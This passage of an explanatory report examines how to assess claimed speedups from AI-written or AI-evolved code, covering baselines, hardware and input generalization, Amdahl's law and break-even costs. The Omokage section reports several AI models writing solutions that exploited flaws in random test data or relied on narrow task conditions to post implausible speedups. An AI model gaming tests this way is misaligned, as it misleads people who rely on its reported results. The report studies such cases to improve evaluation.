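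OpenEvolve started from an open-source balancing program by DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. That program sorts the experts by load, then uses a slow Python loop to assign each one to the least busy GPU with room. Cheng and colleagues also had access to an unpublished program from a leading AI laboratory. It avoids the loop by assigning the sorted experts in a zigzag. With four GPUs, for example, the four busiest experts go to GPUs 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the next four go to GPUs 4, 3, 2 and 1.

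| Program | Time to rebalance | Speedup of the evolved program over it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's open-source program | 540 ms | 146 |
| The laboratory's unpublished program | 19.6 ms | 5.3 |
| OpenEvolve's program | 3.7 ms | 1 |

All three programs balance the load about equally well, so their times can be compared fairly. OpenEvolve's program also uses the zigzag. The Gemini models that wrote it had very probably never seen the laboratory's code, because that code isn't public. The laboratory's engineers had already made their program 27.6 times faster than DeepSeek's, and OpenEvolve's program was 5.3 times faster than theirs, which gives the total speedup of 146.

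Cheng and colleagues report the gain as 5, using the more demanding comparison. (Their summary table lists it as 2, with no explanation of the difference.) Without access to the private code, they could have reported 146 in good faith. A "best known" baseline is only the best one the researchers could find, and large companies working on the same problem in private may well have something better.

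The paper's other problems show the same effect on a smaller scale. One task was to run jobs cheaply on spot instances, which are spare cloud machines that the provider can take back at any time. The evolved policy saved 23.8% more than the simple policy the search started from, but only 7% more than the best published policy. A gain over the starting program means particularly little, since people often begin code evolution from a crude program.

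In another task, ordering database transactions to avoid conflicts, the evolved program worked under easier rules than the baseline. The baseline, a published method called Shortest Makespan First, takes time proportional to the number of transactions and works without full advance information about what each one will read and write. The evolved program had that information and could take time proportional to the square of that number. Its schedules were 34% shorter. Cheng and colleagues knew of no published method for this easier version of the problem, so they had no fairer baseline. Under the original rules, the search found nothing better than Shortest Makespan First.

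### Training methods and their settings

When the baseline is a training method, its performance depends on its settings. An *optimizer* is the rule that adjusts a model's parameters after each batch of training data. Someone must choose its settings, such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, and a bad choice can make a good optimizer look slow. AdamW has been the standard optimizer for language models for years, and many papers have proposed replacements and claimed speedups of 1.4 to 2 times over it.

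*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) retested ten of these alternatives against a carefully tuned AdamW. Many of the earlier papers had taken AdamW's settings from the published recipe for GPT-3. On a model with 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast, which equals the largest speedup that most of those papers claimed.

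Optimizers need different settings, so giving them all the same ones doesn't make a comparison fair. The best value of weight decay, a setting that shrinks the parameters slightly at each step, was about 0.6 for an optimizer called Lion and about 0.1 for AdamW. Wen and colleagues therefore tuned each optimizer separately. They varied one setting at a time over a list of values, kept a change if it lowered the model's prediction error (its *loss*) by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no change helped. They ran this full search for six combinations of model size and amount of data. For six more, they retuned only the settings whose best values changed with scale, and for models with 1.2 billion parameters they extrapolated the settings from the smaller models. A full search for AdamW at that size gave a loss within 0.003 of the loss from the extrapolated settings.

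Speedup in this study means the amount of data AdamW needs to reach a given loss, divided by the amount the other optimizer needs. To find AdamW's figure, the researchers fitted a curve to its loss for each model size,

*L*(*D*) = *α* *D*^(−*B*) + *β*,

where *D* is the amount of training data, and solved for the *D* at which AdamW would match its rival.

No optimizer had a speedup above 1.4. The fastest, such as Muon and Soap, handle the parameters of each layer as a matrix instead of adjusting each number separately. They reached about 1.3 on models with up to 520 million parameters but only about 1.1 at 1.2 billion. At that size, the lower loss no longer improved results on standard tests, where models trained with AdamW averaged 67.15 and those trained with Muon averaged 66.98. A curve fitted to 16 runs predicts that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW for a model with 7 billion parameters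 and an ordinary amount of data. Matrix-based optimizers also do more arithmetic per step. If each step takes 5% longer, a speedup of 1.1 in data becomes about 1.05 in time.

A tuned baseline can still mislead if the test is unusual. The developers of the Sophia optimizer tuned AdamW's learning rate, but their software didn't fully shuffle the training data, which made AdamW's best learning rate much lower than normal. With proper shuffling, Sophia had no significant advantage on models below about 500 million parameters. The ranking of two optimizers can also change late in training, so Wen and colleagues compare only finished runs.

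Their results don't settle which optimizer is best for the largest models, which are far bigger than 1.2 billion parameters. Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K2 model with a variant of Muon, so at least one developer of very large models thought the change worthwhile. Another study from the same period ranked Muon below two other optimizers, AdEMAMix and Mars. Wen and colleagues think this is largely because that study used much smaller batches in its most carefully tuned tests. But the finding about baselines doesn't depend on the ranking, since AdamW gained so much from tuning.

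### Lion and VeLO

Researchers found Lion with an automated search over programs, published in 2023, and claimed that it beat Adam, AdamW's predecessor, on a wide range of tasks. In tests by Wen and colleagues, Lion gave no consistent speedup over AdamW in training language models. It was at most 5% slower and sometimes slightly faster, but its disadvantage grew with model size. Lion does save memory, because it stores one running average for each parameter while AdamW stores two. At 32 bits per number, this saves 4.8 gigabytes for a model with 1.2 billion parameters, which may be a good reason to use Lion on a machine short of memory.

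VeLO was a more compute-intensive attempt to automate optimizer design. It is a neural network that computes the parameter adjustments itself, and its developers trained it on thousands of machine-learning tasks, using more than 4,000 TPU months (a TPU month is one Google AI chip running for a month). They wanted it to outperform standard optimizers such as Adam without any tuning. *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023) reports independent tests of VeLO on a standard set of optimizer benchmarks. In these tests, VeLO had a critical setting that needed tuning for each problem, didn't reliably find better solutions than its competitors, and was no faster at reducing the training loss. Even if VeLO had saved 10% of the computation in every training run, users would have needed 40,000 TPU months of training to save as much computation as was used to create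 it.

### The program already in use

The best known method may be the wrong baseline for a company that can't use it. A company that runs DeepSeek's balancing program, which takes 540 milliseconds, can't install another laboratory's private code. The evolved program would save that company 536 milliseconds at each rebalancing, but it would save the other laboratory only 16, because its private code is already faster than DeepSeek's.

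Comparing a new program with the one in use gives a correct estimate of the saving, but it doesn't show that the new program is the cheapest way to get it. A team that trains with AdamW at a poor learning rate might halve its costs by switching to a new optimizer, but it might also halve them by correcting the learning rate. Someone using a plain Python program to multiply matrices could get a larger speedup by calling an existing library than by switching to a tuned C program. A buyer should therefore compare the new program with the best alternative available for similar money and effort, which may be much better than the program in use and still worse than the best in the world.

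Only a comparison with the best known method, not with the program in use, can support claims about what AI has added to a field.

### A procedure

Before timing anything, the assessor should name the best known method for the task, with its version and date, and say where they looked for it. The obvious places to look are research papers, vendor libraries and public code. If the best method is unavailable or won't run on the same machine, its published running time is still worth reporting, along with the differences in test conditions.

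The baseline should get as much tuning as the new program received. If code evolution tried 300 candidates on a particular chip and input size, the baseline's settings should get a similar number of trials on the same chip and input size. Conventional autotuning can often run these trials. The tuning should use the same measure of success and the same test data, and the assessor should record how much computation each side received. If the claim is about code evolution itself, the baseline should be a simpler search with the same budget.

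The assessor should report the speedup over three baselines: the program in use, the same program after easy improvements such as switching on the compiler, and the best known method. The report should also include the running times, so that readers who use a different program can work out their own speedup.

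## Whether the gain holds on other hardware and other inputs

A new program can beat a well-tuned baseline on one chip and lose to it on another. Code evolution makes this likely because the search keeps whatever helps on the evaluator's chips, input sizes and data, even if it slows the program elsewhere. Popular benchmarks also test only limited conditions. According to *AKG kernel Agent* (2025), which describes a system that writes kernels, the 100 single-operation tasks in KernelBench all have fixed input shapes. The paper introduces a benchmark of 200 operations that focuses on changing shapes.

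A change of number format can change which version of a program is fastest. A kernel that needs an intermediate result twice can either store it and fetch it later, or compute it again. *Omokage* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI-written GPU programs, reports that Nvidia's B300 chip can do 75 trillion 32-bit operations and move 7.7 terabytes of data a second. At those rates, it can do about 39 operations in the time it takes to fetch one 32-bit number, so repeating a 30-operation calculation is faster than fetching its result. In 64-bit arithmetic the chip does only 1.2 trillion operations a second, and the same recalculation takes 24 times as long as the fetch. A search that scored programs only on 32-bit inputs would keep the recalculation. Chips also differ in their ratio of arithmetic speed to memory speed, so moving to another chip can reverse the choice too.

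### Moving to another chip

*Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) presented AlphaTensor, which searched for algorithms by playing a game in which it lost a point for each multiplication. For 4×4 matrices, it found more than 14,000 different methods that use 49 multiplications. A score based only on the number of multiplications can't show which of these methods are faster.

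The researchers therefore also ran searches that rewarded measured speed, one on an Nvidia V100 GPU and one on a Google TPU. The resulting algorithms multiplied large matrices 10 to 20% faster than the usual methods on the same chip. Neither algorithm did as well on the other chip. Both chips date from 2017, so these percentages are weak evidence of the speedup on current hardware.

In *KernelBenchX*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected AI-written kernels for 176 tasks and timed the correct ones on six Nvidia GPUs from four generations. They measured each speedup against PyTorch on the same GPU, so a slow chip doesn't lower the speedup by itself. For the median kernel, the highest speedup was 2.15 times the lowest, and in the worst case it was 21.4 times the lowest. At the median ratio, a kernel that is 1.5 times as fast as PyTorch on its best chip runs at only 0.7 times PyTorch's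 speed on its worst. On the A100, 18% of the correct kernels were slower than uncompiled PyTorch, compared with 76% of the same kernels on the L20.

The study doesn't show how much of a gain survives when a kernel tuned for one chip runs on another, because the researchers didn't tune the kernels for a particular chip. There was also little gain to lose, since the median speedup across all the chips was 1.0008. Some of the variation may come from PyTorch, which could be better tuned for some chips than for others. But the kernels were written in Triton, a language whose compiler adapts the code to each chip. A kernel that instead uses one generation's special instructions may not run on another generation at all.

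### Conditions that a program relies on

In Omokage, Zhang and colleagues asked 28 AI models to convert 30 numerical programs from ordinary C into GPU code for the B300. The models had no budget limit and couldn't see the final tests. An AI reviewer then read each solution and listed the conditions of the task that it relied on but that the program's general use would not guarantee. The reviewer's instructions gave four examples:

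- The input values stay within certain limits.
- The user needs only part of the results.
- Some other stated condition holds, such as a range for a parameter.
- The tests never ran part of the code, so nobody knows whether it works.

The researchers did not count reliance on a stated condition as a fault, because the rules allow it, but someone who reuses the program elsewhere needs to know about it. The lists are not fully reliable. A second AI reviewer examined 180 of the sessions and agreed with the first in 149 on whether the solution relied on such a condition. In 30 of the other 31, only the first reviewer reported one.

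A typical condition was the size of the input numbers. To use the B300's fast 16-bit matrix circuits without losing accuracy, some programs split each 32-bit number into a large part and a small correction. 18 solutions fixed the scale of this split, which worked because the task limited inputs to between −1 and 1. One such program, by Claude Opus 5.5, had errors of up to 1.66 times the allowed limit when the inputs were around 0.00001.

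Random test data can also create a shortcut by accident. In an earlier round, the shortest-paths task used random whole-number distances from 0 to 256. So many of them were zero that the shortest distance between any two points was also zero. Four models wrote solutions that exploited this and ran 24 to 78 times faster than the hardware limit for the standard algorithm. In another task, five models replaced a general method for solving equations with one that works well only on matrices with large diagonal entries. Zhang and colleagues switched to measured internet delays for the first task and a general matrix for the second, then ran all the models again. The shortcuts disappeared, and only one new solution to either task beat its hardware limit, by using lower precision.

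Other gains are real but depend on how people use the program. One task simulates heat spreading through a block in small time steps. Gemini 4 Neon wrote a program that converts the temperatures into waves, which lets it cover many time steps in a single calculation. This takes 11 to 25 milliseconds however many steps it skips. Zhang and colleagues compared this program with ones that calculate each step.

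| Time steps per call | Speed of Neon's program |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 56 | Slower than code from AN5D, a published code generator |
| 128 | About equal to the best step-by-step program by an AI model |
| 256 or more | Faster than every step-by-step program in the comparison |
| 1,046 (the benchmark) | 22 times as fast as AN5D's code |

The benchmark checks only the final temperatures. Some applications, such as certain kinds of seismic imaging, need every intermediate state, so they can't skip 256 steps at a time.

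### Bin packing on new data

In online bin packing, items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and a program must immediately choose a bin for each while trying to use as few bins as possible. A standard rule called Best Fit puts each item in the fullest bin that has room. FunSearch evolved rules that beat Best Fit on two kinds of randomly generated items, and later systems evolved more rules.

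*Beyond the Hype* (Sim, Renau and Hart, 2025) retested five evolved rules and five hand-designed ones on 6,064 problems from 12 collections. Best Fit came first overall and on ten of the collections. The table compares it with a rule that FunSearch evolved on item sizes from a Weibull distribution, in this case a bell-like curve. The figures are the bins used beyond a theoretical minimum, as a percentage.

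| Test problems | Best Fit | Evolved rule |
|---|---|---|
| Same distribution, 1,000 items | 4.63% | 3.66% |
| Same distribution, 5,000 items | 4.14% | 0.69% |
| Same distribution, 10,000 items | 4.00% | 0.37% |
| The 12 collections | 5.85% | 113.21% |

One of FunSearch's bin-packing rules removed about nine-tenths of Best Fit's waste on 10,000 items of the kind it evolved on, but it used more than twice the minimum number of bins across the 12 test collections. It was the worst of the ten rules even on a collection that used a Weibull distribution, as its original items did, but with different parameters. Another FunSearch rule generalized better and came second overall, although it was not the outright winner on any collection.

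*An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (Herrmann and Pallez, 2025) explains why that second rule succeeds on its own data, where bins hold 150 and items range from 20 to 100. A gap smaller than 20 is wasted because no later item can fit into it. The rule allows gaps of up to 7. Otherwise it uses only bins that would have more than 21 left, opening a new one if necessary. For example, Best Fit might put an item of 60 into a bin with 75 left and waste 15, while the evolved rule would use a roomier bin.

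This strategy works only if enough items arrive later to fill the roomier bins. With fewer than about 90 items, the rule did worse than Best Fit. The strategy also relies on there being no small items, which could fill the gaps it avoids. Herrmann and Pallez turned the idea into a simple rule with two adjustable thresholds. It beat all the evolved rules they tested when they chose the thresholds separately for each distribution, which took minutes on a laptop. With fixed thresholds, their rule is just as specialized as the evolved ones.

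### A dispute over sorting

Human-written changes can have equally uneven effects. Klauser (2024), in *[libc++] Simplify the implementation of std::sort a bit*, reorganized the sort function in LLVM's C++ library. LLVM, a widely used compiler project, had earlier adopted routines found by AlphaDev. Klauser presented the change as a simplification and made no claim about speed.

Three weeks later, Kornienko (2024) reported in a comment under the same title that sorting had become 5 to 25% slower, depending on the platform. Lists of more than 5,000 items sorted 1.3 to 2 times as fast, but Kornienko's production code used shorter lists, "which makes the improvement irrelevant to us". LLVM's developers reverted the change because of the slowdown on small inputs. On October 30, Klauser restored it, writing in *Reapply "[libc++] Simplify the implementation of std::sort a bit"* (2024) that it also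 fixed an earlier slowdown on large inputs and was desirable overall.

Both sides had a reasonable case, because a shared library has many users, and they sort different mixes of short and long lists. If short lists take 25% more time and long ones sort 1.3 times as fast, the change saves time only for users who spend more than about 52% of their sorting time on long lists. With the most favorable figures, a 5% increase and a speedup of 2, the threshold falls to 9%. Judging whether the change saves time across all users requires knowing what they sort.

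### When a narrow gain is enough

A company that runs the same operation on the same kind of chip millions of times a day can benefit from a program that is fast only there. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) reports that the top five operations took about 64% of GPU time in a fleet of more than 10,000 AI chips. Kernels specialized for those five could be very valuable even if they were useless for anything else. But the kernels already in production are hard to improve. On a benchmark of 440 common input shapes from the fleet's records, none of six leading coding agents matched them.

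A narrow gain is also less of a problem if a company can afford to repeat the search for each new chip. Sim and colleagues cite an estimate of $800 to $1,400 for one FunSearch experiment. In Omokage, Gemini 4 Neon's 30 sessions cost $421 at list prices, or about $14 per program. *AI as a Compiler* (2026) treats specialization as the normal procedure. In that paper, GPT-6 Astra generates separate low-level code for each of three generations of Nvidia chips, at fixed problem sizes.

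New chips can be harder for AI models to write code for. *PTXBench* (2026) reports that writing low-level code directly can be less effective on Nvidia's Blackwell generation than using a higher-level language. One suggested reason is that the models saw less code for these chips in training. Newer models seem better at writing it. In Omokage, four of them wrote 26 programs with instructions for Blackwell's new matrix circuits, even though the study's standard build settings didn't support those instructions. Each new version of a program also needs more testing and maintenance.

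### A test plan

Before the search starts, the assessor should withhold some of the input shapes from the evaluator. Novikov and colleagues did this for the Gemini kernel. They collected input shapes from real users, then used half for the search and the other half for testing. If the speedup is much smaller on the unseen shapes, the program is probably specialized for the shapes used in the search. The unseen set should also include the awkward sizes used in correctness tests. In Omokage, one matrix program by Kimi K3 passed the main tests but gave wrong answers for matrices of side 6,469, 8,191 and 16,381, all prime numbers.

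The next test is to time both programs on a second chip, preferably one the company already owns or expects to buy. Results from before and after retuning both programs for that chip are worth reporting, because the difference shows how much work a future move would require.

To test on real traffic, the assessor records the inputs the program receives over a typical period and runs both versions on them. The recording should keep the inputs' values as well as their sizes, since the random distances in Omokage had the right format but made the problem trivial. The difference in total time between the two versions is the saving for this workload.

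The assessor should also report what share of cases become slower, how much of the total time they account for, and how much the worst one slows down. An average can hide all of this. In KernelBenchX, the median speedup was almost exactly 1, yet 46.6% of correct kernels were slower than PyTorch.

If the inputs on which the new method is slower are easy to recognize, the program can check for them and use the old method instead. Neon's heat program similarly calculates each step in the ordinary way when there are fewer than 56 steps. The check takes time, so any timing of the program should include it.

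## From a faster component to savings in the whole system

Even a kernel that is faster on every chip and input speeds up only its own part of a job. A short formula gives the saving for the whole job.

### Amdahl's law

Suppose a job takes time *T*, and one part of it accounts for a fraction *f* of that time. The part takes *fT* and everything else takes (1 − *f*)*T*. If a new program speeds up the part by a factor of *s*, the part takes *fT*/*s* and the rest takes as long as before. So

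new time / old time = 1 − *f* + *f*/*s*,

and the end-to-end saving is

1 − (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*) = *f*(1 − 1/*s*).

The saving is the part's share of the job, *f*, multiplied by the fraction by which the part's own running time falls. It can't exceed *f*, however fast the part becomes.

This is Amdahl's law, named after Gene Amdahl of IBM. His 1967 paper *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities* was about computers with many processors, which speed up only the work that programmers can divide among them. The same arithmetic applies to speeding up any part of a job. In an example from Saylor Academy, one part of a program takes 75% of the original running time and another takes 25%. Doubling the speed of the first part makes the whole program 1.6 times as fast, while making the second part five times as fast makes the program only 1.25 times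 as fast.

### Working back from published figures

When an announcement gives both the component's speedup and the total saving, the formula also gives the component's share:

*f* = saving / (1 − 1/*s*).

AlphaEvolve rewrote the Gemini kernel's rule for dividing a large matrix multiplication into blocks that suit the chip. Novikov and colleagues report that the new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' rule and reduced Gemini's training time by 1%. A speedup of 1.23 saves 18.7% of the kernel's time, so the kernel's share of training time was 0.01/0.187, or about 5.3%. If "23%" instead means 23% less time, the share was 4.3%. Rounding matters more than this ambiguity, because any saving from 0.5% to 1.5% rounds to 1%, so the share could be from about 2% to 8%.

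The estimate assumes that the 23% is an average weighted by running time and that the chips did no other useful work while the kernel ran. Matrix multiplication usually takes far more than 5% of a large model's training time, so either this kernel did only some of the multiplications or one of the assumptions is wrong.

The gap between the component's speedup and the whole system's is wider for AlphaDev's sorting routines. *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms* (Mankowitz and Michi, 2023) reports speedups of up to 70% for short sequences and about 1.7% for sequences of more than 250,000 items. A program that sorts a long sequence repeatedly splits it into smaller pieces and calls the short routines along the way. Making these routines 70% faster cuts their running time by 41%, while making the whole sort 1.7% faster cuts its running time by about 1.7%. If the short routines achieved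 the full 70% speedup, they originally took about 4% of the time for a long sort. If they were typically only 20% faster, their share was about 10%.

Almost all programs do more than sort. If sorting long lists takes 10% of a program's running time, AlphaDev's routines reduce the total by about 0.17%. This saving can still be worthwhile because the LLVM library that adopted the routines has millions of users.

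### A 32.5% faster attention kernel

AlphaEvolve also sped up an attention kernel for a model that Google runs at large scale. Novikov and colleagues reported a speedup of "up to" 32.5% in the announcement and 32% in the technical paper. Neither document gives the kernel's share of the model's running time, so the table shows the saving for several possible shares.

| Attention's share of running time | Saving if 32.5% means a speedup of 1.325 | Saving if it means 32.5% less time |
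|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 2.5% | 3.3% |
| 20% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| 40% | 9.8% | 13.0% |
| 60% | 14.7% | 19.5% |

The share depends on how people use the model. Attention compares each word with the others, so the attention work in reading a text grows with the square of the text's length. A service that answers short questions is probably near the top of the table, and one that processes long documents may be near the bottom.

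AlphaEvolve also made the steps just before and after the kernel 15% faster. Savings from separate parts can be added together if each part's share is measured against the original running time. If attention took 20% of the time and these steps took 5%, the total saving would be 4.9% + 0.7%, or about 5.6%.

### Why 0.7% may be worth more

The 0.7% of computing capacity that AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule recovers needs no such conversion, because it is already a share of Google's whole fleet. A machine that has run out of memory can't accept more jobs even if half its processors are free, and those processors are then stranded. The rule reduces this waste by choosing a better machine for each job. It calculates *c*, the fraction of a machine's free processors that the job would take, and *m*, the fraction of its free memory, and gives the machine a score of

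−(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*).

The sum of the last two terms is smallest when *c* and *m* are equal, so the rule favors machines on which the job would take equal shares of the free processors and memory. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 8 processors and 32 gigabytes free scores −2.5. One with 4 processors and 64 gigabytes free scores about −4.9, so the job goes to the first machine. On the second, the job would have left 2 processors and 56 gigabytes free, and much of that memory might have gone unused.

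Novikov and colleagues first tested the rule in a simulator, on recent workloads that the search had not used. Google then installed it across its fleet, and measurements there confirmed the result, though only Google can check them.

The 1% saving in Gemini's training would be worth as much as the 0.7% only if that training made up 70% of Google's computing costs, which seems unlikely because Google also runs a search engine, a video site and a cloud business. If attention takes 20% of the running time of the model with the faster kernel, the kernel saves 4.9% of that time, and running the model would have to make up 14% of Google's computing costs for the saving to match the 0.7%. These comparisons assume that the recovered capacity costs as much as the fleet average, but stranded processors and memory may well be cheaper than the AI chips that train Gemini.

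### Component and total figures from 2026

Many announcements still give a figure only for the improved component. In their 2026 update on AlphaEvolve, Novikov and colleagues report that software takes up nearly 9% less storage space, but they don't give a figure for savings in the systems that run it.

In *FastKernels*, a much fuller comparison, Oliaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) had five AI agents rewrite more than 130 operations from 11 AI models and compared the results with the kernels in production software. Tested in isolation, the kernels from four of the agents ran 1.6 to 6.6 times as fast on average, depending on the agent and the size of the component. Inside the complete models, the best agent's average speedup was 1.25-fold. That figure combines a 1.44-fold improvement in response time with a 1.08-fold increase in work done per second, and the 1.08 is the relevant figure for a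 company that wants to rent fewer GPUs.

As Amdahl's law predicts, the gains were largest where the rewritten kernels took most of the running time. One image-recognition model became up to 2.2 times as fast, while large language models stayed within 6% of their original speed. But the law explains only part of the drop from kernel speedups to whole-model speedups. The researchers tried 110 times to install an agent's full set of winning kernels in a model, and only 22 of the models ran correctly, so they had to leave out the kernels that failed. Some kernels also did worse in combination. One large component was 30.3 times as fast with the standard smaller kernels inside it, but only 7.2 times as fast with the agent's own.

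Component speed was also a bad guide to which agent was most useful. On the largest components, Claude Code achieved an average speedup of 4.74x, compared with 3.05x for another agent, KDA. But after the researchers removed the failing kernels, KDA's kernel sets worked in all 11 models, while Claude Code's worked in only six.

Meta has published both component speedups and whole-system gains for its kernel-writing system, though not for the same programs. *KernelEvolve* (2025) reports speedups of 1.25x to 17x on production workloads. *KernelEvolve* (2026) reports that one advertising model handles over 60% more requests on the same hardware and another trains over 25% faster. Handling 60% more requests saves 37.5% of the machine time per request. If the new kernels produced all of that gain, the old ones must have taken at least 37.5% of the original machine time, or 75% if the new ones were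 twice as fast. Such shares are possible, but Meta doesn't report how much faster the kernels in that model became.

OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the company's production kernels, and that its kernel work reduced the end-to-end cost of running the model by 20%. OpenAI gives only this total, which is more useful for estimating value than a list of kernel speedups. However, OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* claims only that the kernel work "helped" to achieve the 20%, so there may have been other causes.

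Another approach is to optimize the whole job from the start. *ATTUNE* (2026) describes an agent that tunes how a language model's training runs across many GPUs. For GLM-4.5, the agent raised training speed from 728 tokens (pieces of text) per second per GPU under the public settings to 1,119. This 1.54-fold speedup reduces GPU time by 35%.

End-to-end speedups, like component speedups, depend on the baseline. *LLM4LLM* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports average end-to-end speedups of 3.91× and 6.98× for ten language models on two Nvidia chips. Both are larger than its best average of 2.745× on a separate set of kernel tasks. The system starts from a given script for running a model, which is probably much easier to improve than the production software in FastKernels.

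### What the law leaves out

Amdahl's law assumes that the parts of a job run one after another. In large training runs, GPUs often calculate and exchange data at the same time. Suppose each step has 60 milliseconds of calculation and 50 milliseconds of data transfer, and the two overlap completely, so the step takes 60 milliseconds. If a new kernel halves the calculation to 30 milliseconds, the step still takes 50 because of the transfer. The saving is 17%, whereas the formula would predict 50%, with *f* = 1 because calculation ran during the whole step.

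The bottleneck has now moved from calculation to data transfer, so an even faster kernel would save nothing. In *A2Optimizer*, Lee, Jeun and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of shift when AI agents tuned the software that runs language models. Each accepted change could move the bottleneck, so they had to analyze the system again before choosing what to work on next. A share measured before the first change may be badly wrong after the third.

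A new kernel can also save time elsewhere in the system. Some of Meta's chips lacked kernels for certain operations, so the company had to run those steps on separate machines. According to *KernelEvolve*, this added 10 to 20 milliseconds of network delay, which disappears once the chip can run every step.

For these reasons, the best test is to time the complete job with the old and new components. If the measured saving is far from the formula's prediction, the cause may be overlap, a mistake in the estimated share, or a side effect on another part of the program.

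Saving time doesn't always save money. A company that rents GPUs by the hour can stop paying sooner, but one that owns its GPUs has already paid for them and gains little if they then sit idle. Lee and colleagues treat GPUs and power as fixed costs for companies that sell access to language models. On that assumption, faster software benefits these companies only if they can sell the extra output.

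Lower costs can also increase use. If the cost per request falls by 20% and people make 25% more requests, the total bill doesn't change, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. The company still benefits because it gets 25% more work done, but its spending and electricity use won't fall. OpenAI describes its own gains as more useful work from the same computing power.

### What the improvement costs

Most candidates in a search fail, and testing them takes expensive hardware. Lee and colleagues ran an ordinary tuning loop for 24 hours on a server with eight H100 GPUs. Benchmarking 17 candidates took 18.8 of those hours, and 11.3 hours went to the 11 that were useless. Replacing most of the tests with a simulator reduced the GPU time per candidate from about 1.2 hours to about 0.25 hours, but someone has to build the simulator and keep it accurate.

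AI can also reduce engineering costs. Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve cut the time needed to optimize the Gemini kernel to days. The work previously took "several months" according to the technical paper, or "weeks" according to the announcement. This counts as a saving only if engineers would otherwise have done the work. They still need to review the new program, install it and fix whatever breaks.

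The gain from a faster kernel may not last long. Meta plans four generations of its own AI chip within two years, and each will need newly tuned kernels. The existing software that a new kernel is compared against also improves. Oliaro and colleagues compared two versions of vLLM, a popular program for running language models, released about four months apart. The typical model ran 1% to 9% faster on the newer version, depending on the chip and the measure. A company whose custom kernel saves 5% might get a similar gain from the next free upgrade, and may have to adapt the kernel to work with it.

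### A break-even calculation

Let *C* be the yearly cost of the whole job, *g* the end-to-end saving, and *r* the fraction of that saving the company can turn into money or useful work. Let *K* be the one-time cost of search, engineering and validation, *M* the yearly cost of maintenance, and *L* the number of years before the new program becomes obsolete. The net value is

*L*(*grC* − *M*) − *K*,

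so the project breaks even when

*C* = (*M* + *K*/*L*) / (*gr*).

The table applies this to two imaginary companies using a kernel like Gemini's, which saves 1% of the whole job. The assumptions are that the kernel lasts one year, that the large company can use 80% of the freed time, and that the small one rents GPUs by the hour and can use all of it. The small company's validation cost covers 24 hours on eight GPUs at $3 per GPU-hour, and its engineering cost covers two weeks at $4,000 a week. The search costs include failed attempts.

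| | Large fleet | Small company |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost of the job | $500 million | $200,000 |
| Usable saving | $4 million | $2,000 |
| Search | $20,000 | $500 |
| Engineering | $100,000 | $8,000 |
| Validation | $100,000 | $600 |
| Maintenance | $50,000 | $2,000 |
| Net value | $3.73 million | −$9,100 |
| Yearly job cost needed to break even | $34 million | $1.1 million |

The large company would still make money if the project cost ten times as much. At the original cost, it would break even with a saving of 0.07%. The small company would need about 5.6%, so if the kernel takes 5.3% of the running time, as in the Gemini estimate, no speedup of that kernel could pay for the project.

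The small company has better options. If someone else adds the faster kernel to a library it already uses, it saves the $2,000 for little more than the cost of an upgrade. It could also look for savings across the whole job. If its training settings are poorly chosen, a 35% saving like ATTUNE's would be worth $70,000 a year.

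## Verifying claims from systems that outsiders cannot use

A break-even calculation requires a reliable figure for the saving, but many published savings come from systems that only their owners can run. Outsiders can still often check what such a system produces. Google hasn't published AlphaEvolve's code, but the system's arrangement of 593 spheres is a list of coordinates, so anyone with a laptop can confirm that no two spheres overlap. An assessor should therefore ask whether outsiders can test the result itself.

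### A ladder of evidence

The table ranks five kinds of evidence, strongest first, by how much an outsider has to take on trust.

| Evidence | What an outsider still has to trust | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A proof checked by computer | That the formal statement matches the claim | The exponent of 9/4 for matrix multiplication |
| Released code that others can time | That the test inputs resemble real use | Sakana's kernels |
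| An independent rerun of the method | That the rerun is close enough to the original | Open versions of AlphaEvolve |
| Internal measurements | The company's baseline, workload and timing | The 0.7% of Google's computing capacity |
| A customer's testimonial | All of these, and the choice of which customers to quote | Klarna's doubled training speed |

Testing released code is a stronger check than a rerun because a company can't easily explain away a failure. Sakana, for example, apologized and revised its results after outsiders timed its kernels. When a rerun fails, the company can say, perhaps correctly, that the outsiders did something differently.

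A claim near the top of the table is more reliable, but not necessarily more useful. The evidence for the 9/4 exponent is excellent, but the result isn't expected to affect practical computing. A careful internal measurement, by contrast, may describe a saving of millions of dollars.

### How outsiders checked the 9/4 exponent

The 9/4 result came from a model that OpenAI has not released or named. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* calls it only an "internal frontier model". The first half of the result, released by OpenAI in early October, is a proof that algorithms exist with exponents arbitrarily close to 9/4. The second half, a 111-page manuscript dated November 24, proves that no algorithm can have an exponent below 9/4.

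Human researchers have reproduced the October half several times. OpenAI's proof covered only the complex numbers. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) extended it to every field, meaning every number system with ordinary addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) did the same more directly. OpenAI also proved that the algorithms exist but did not construct them. Pass constructed one, and *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) also gives one.

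One step of Pass's construction is short enough to check by hand. Suppose someone wants to multiply one polynomial *A* by *c* + 1 others, *P*₁ to *P*_(*c*+1), using only *c* multiplications. They multiply *A* by each difference *P*_*j* − *zP*_(*j*+1), where *z* is the polynomials' variable, then multiply the *j*th result by *z*^(*j*−1) and add everything up. The terms in the middle cancel:

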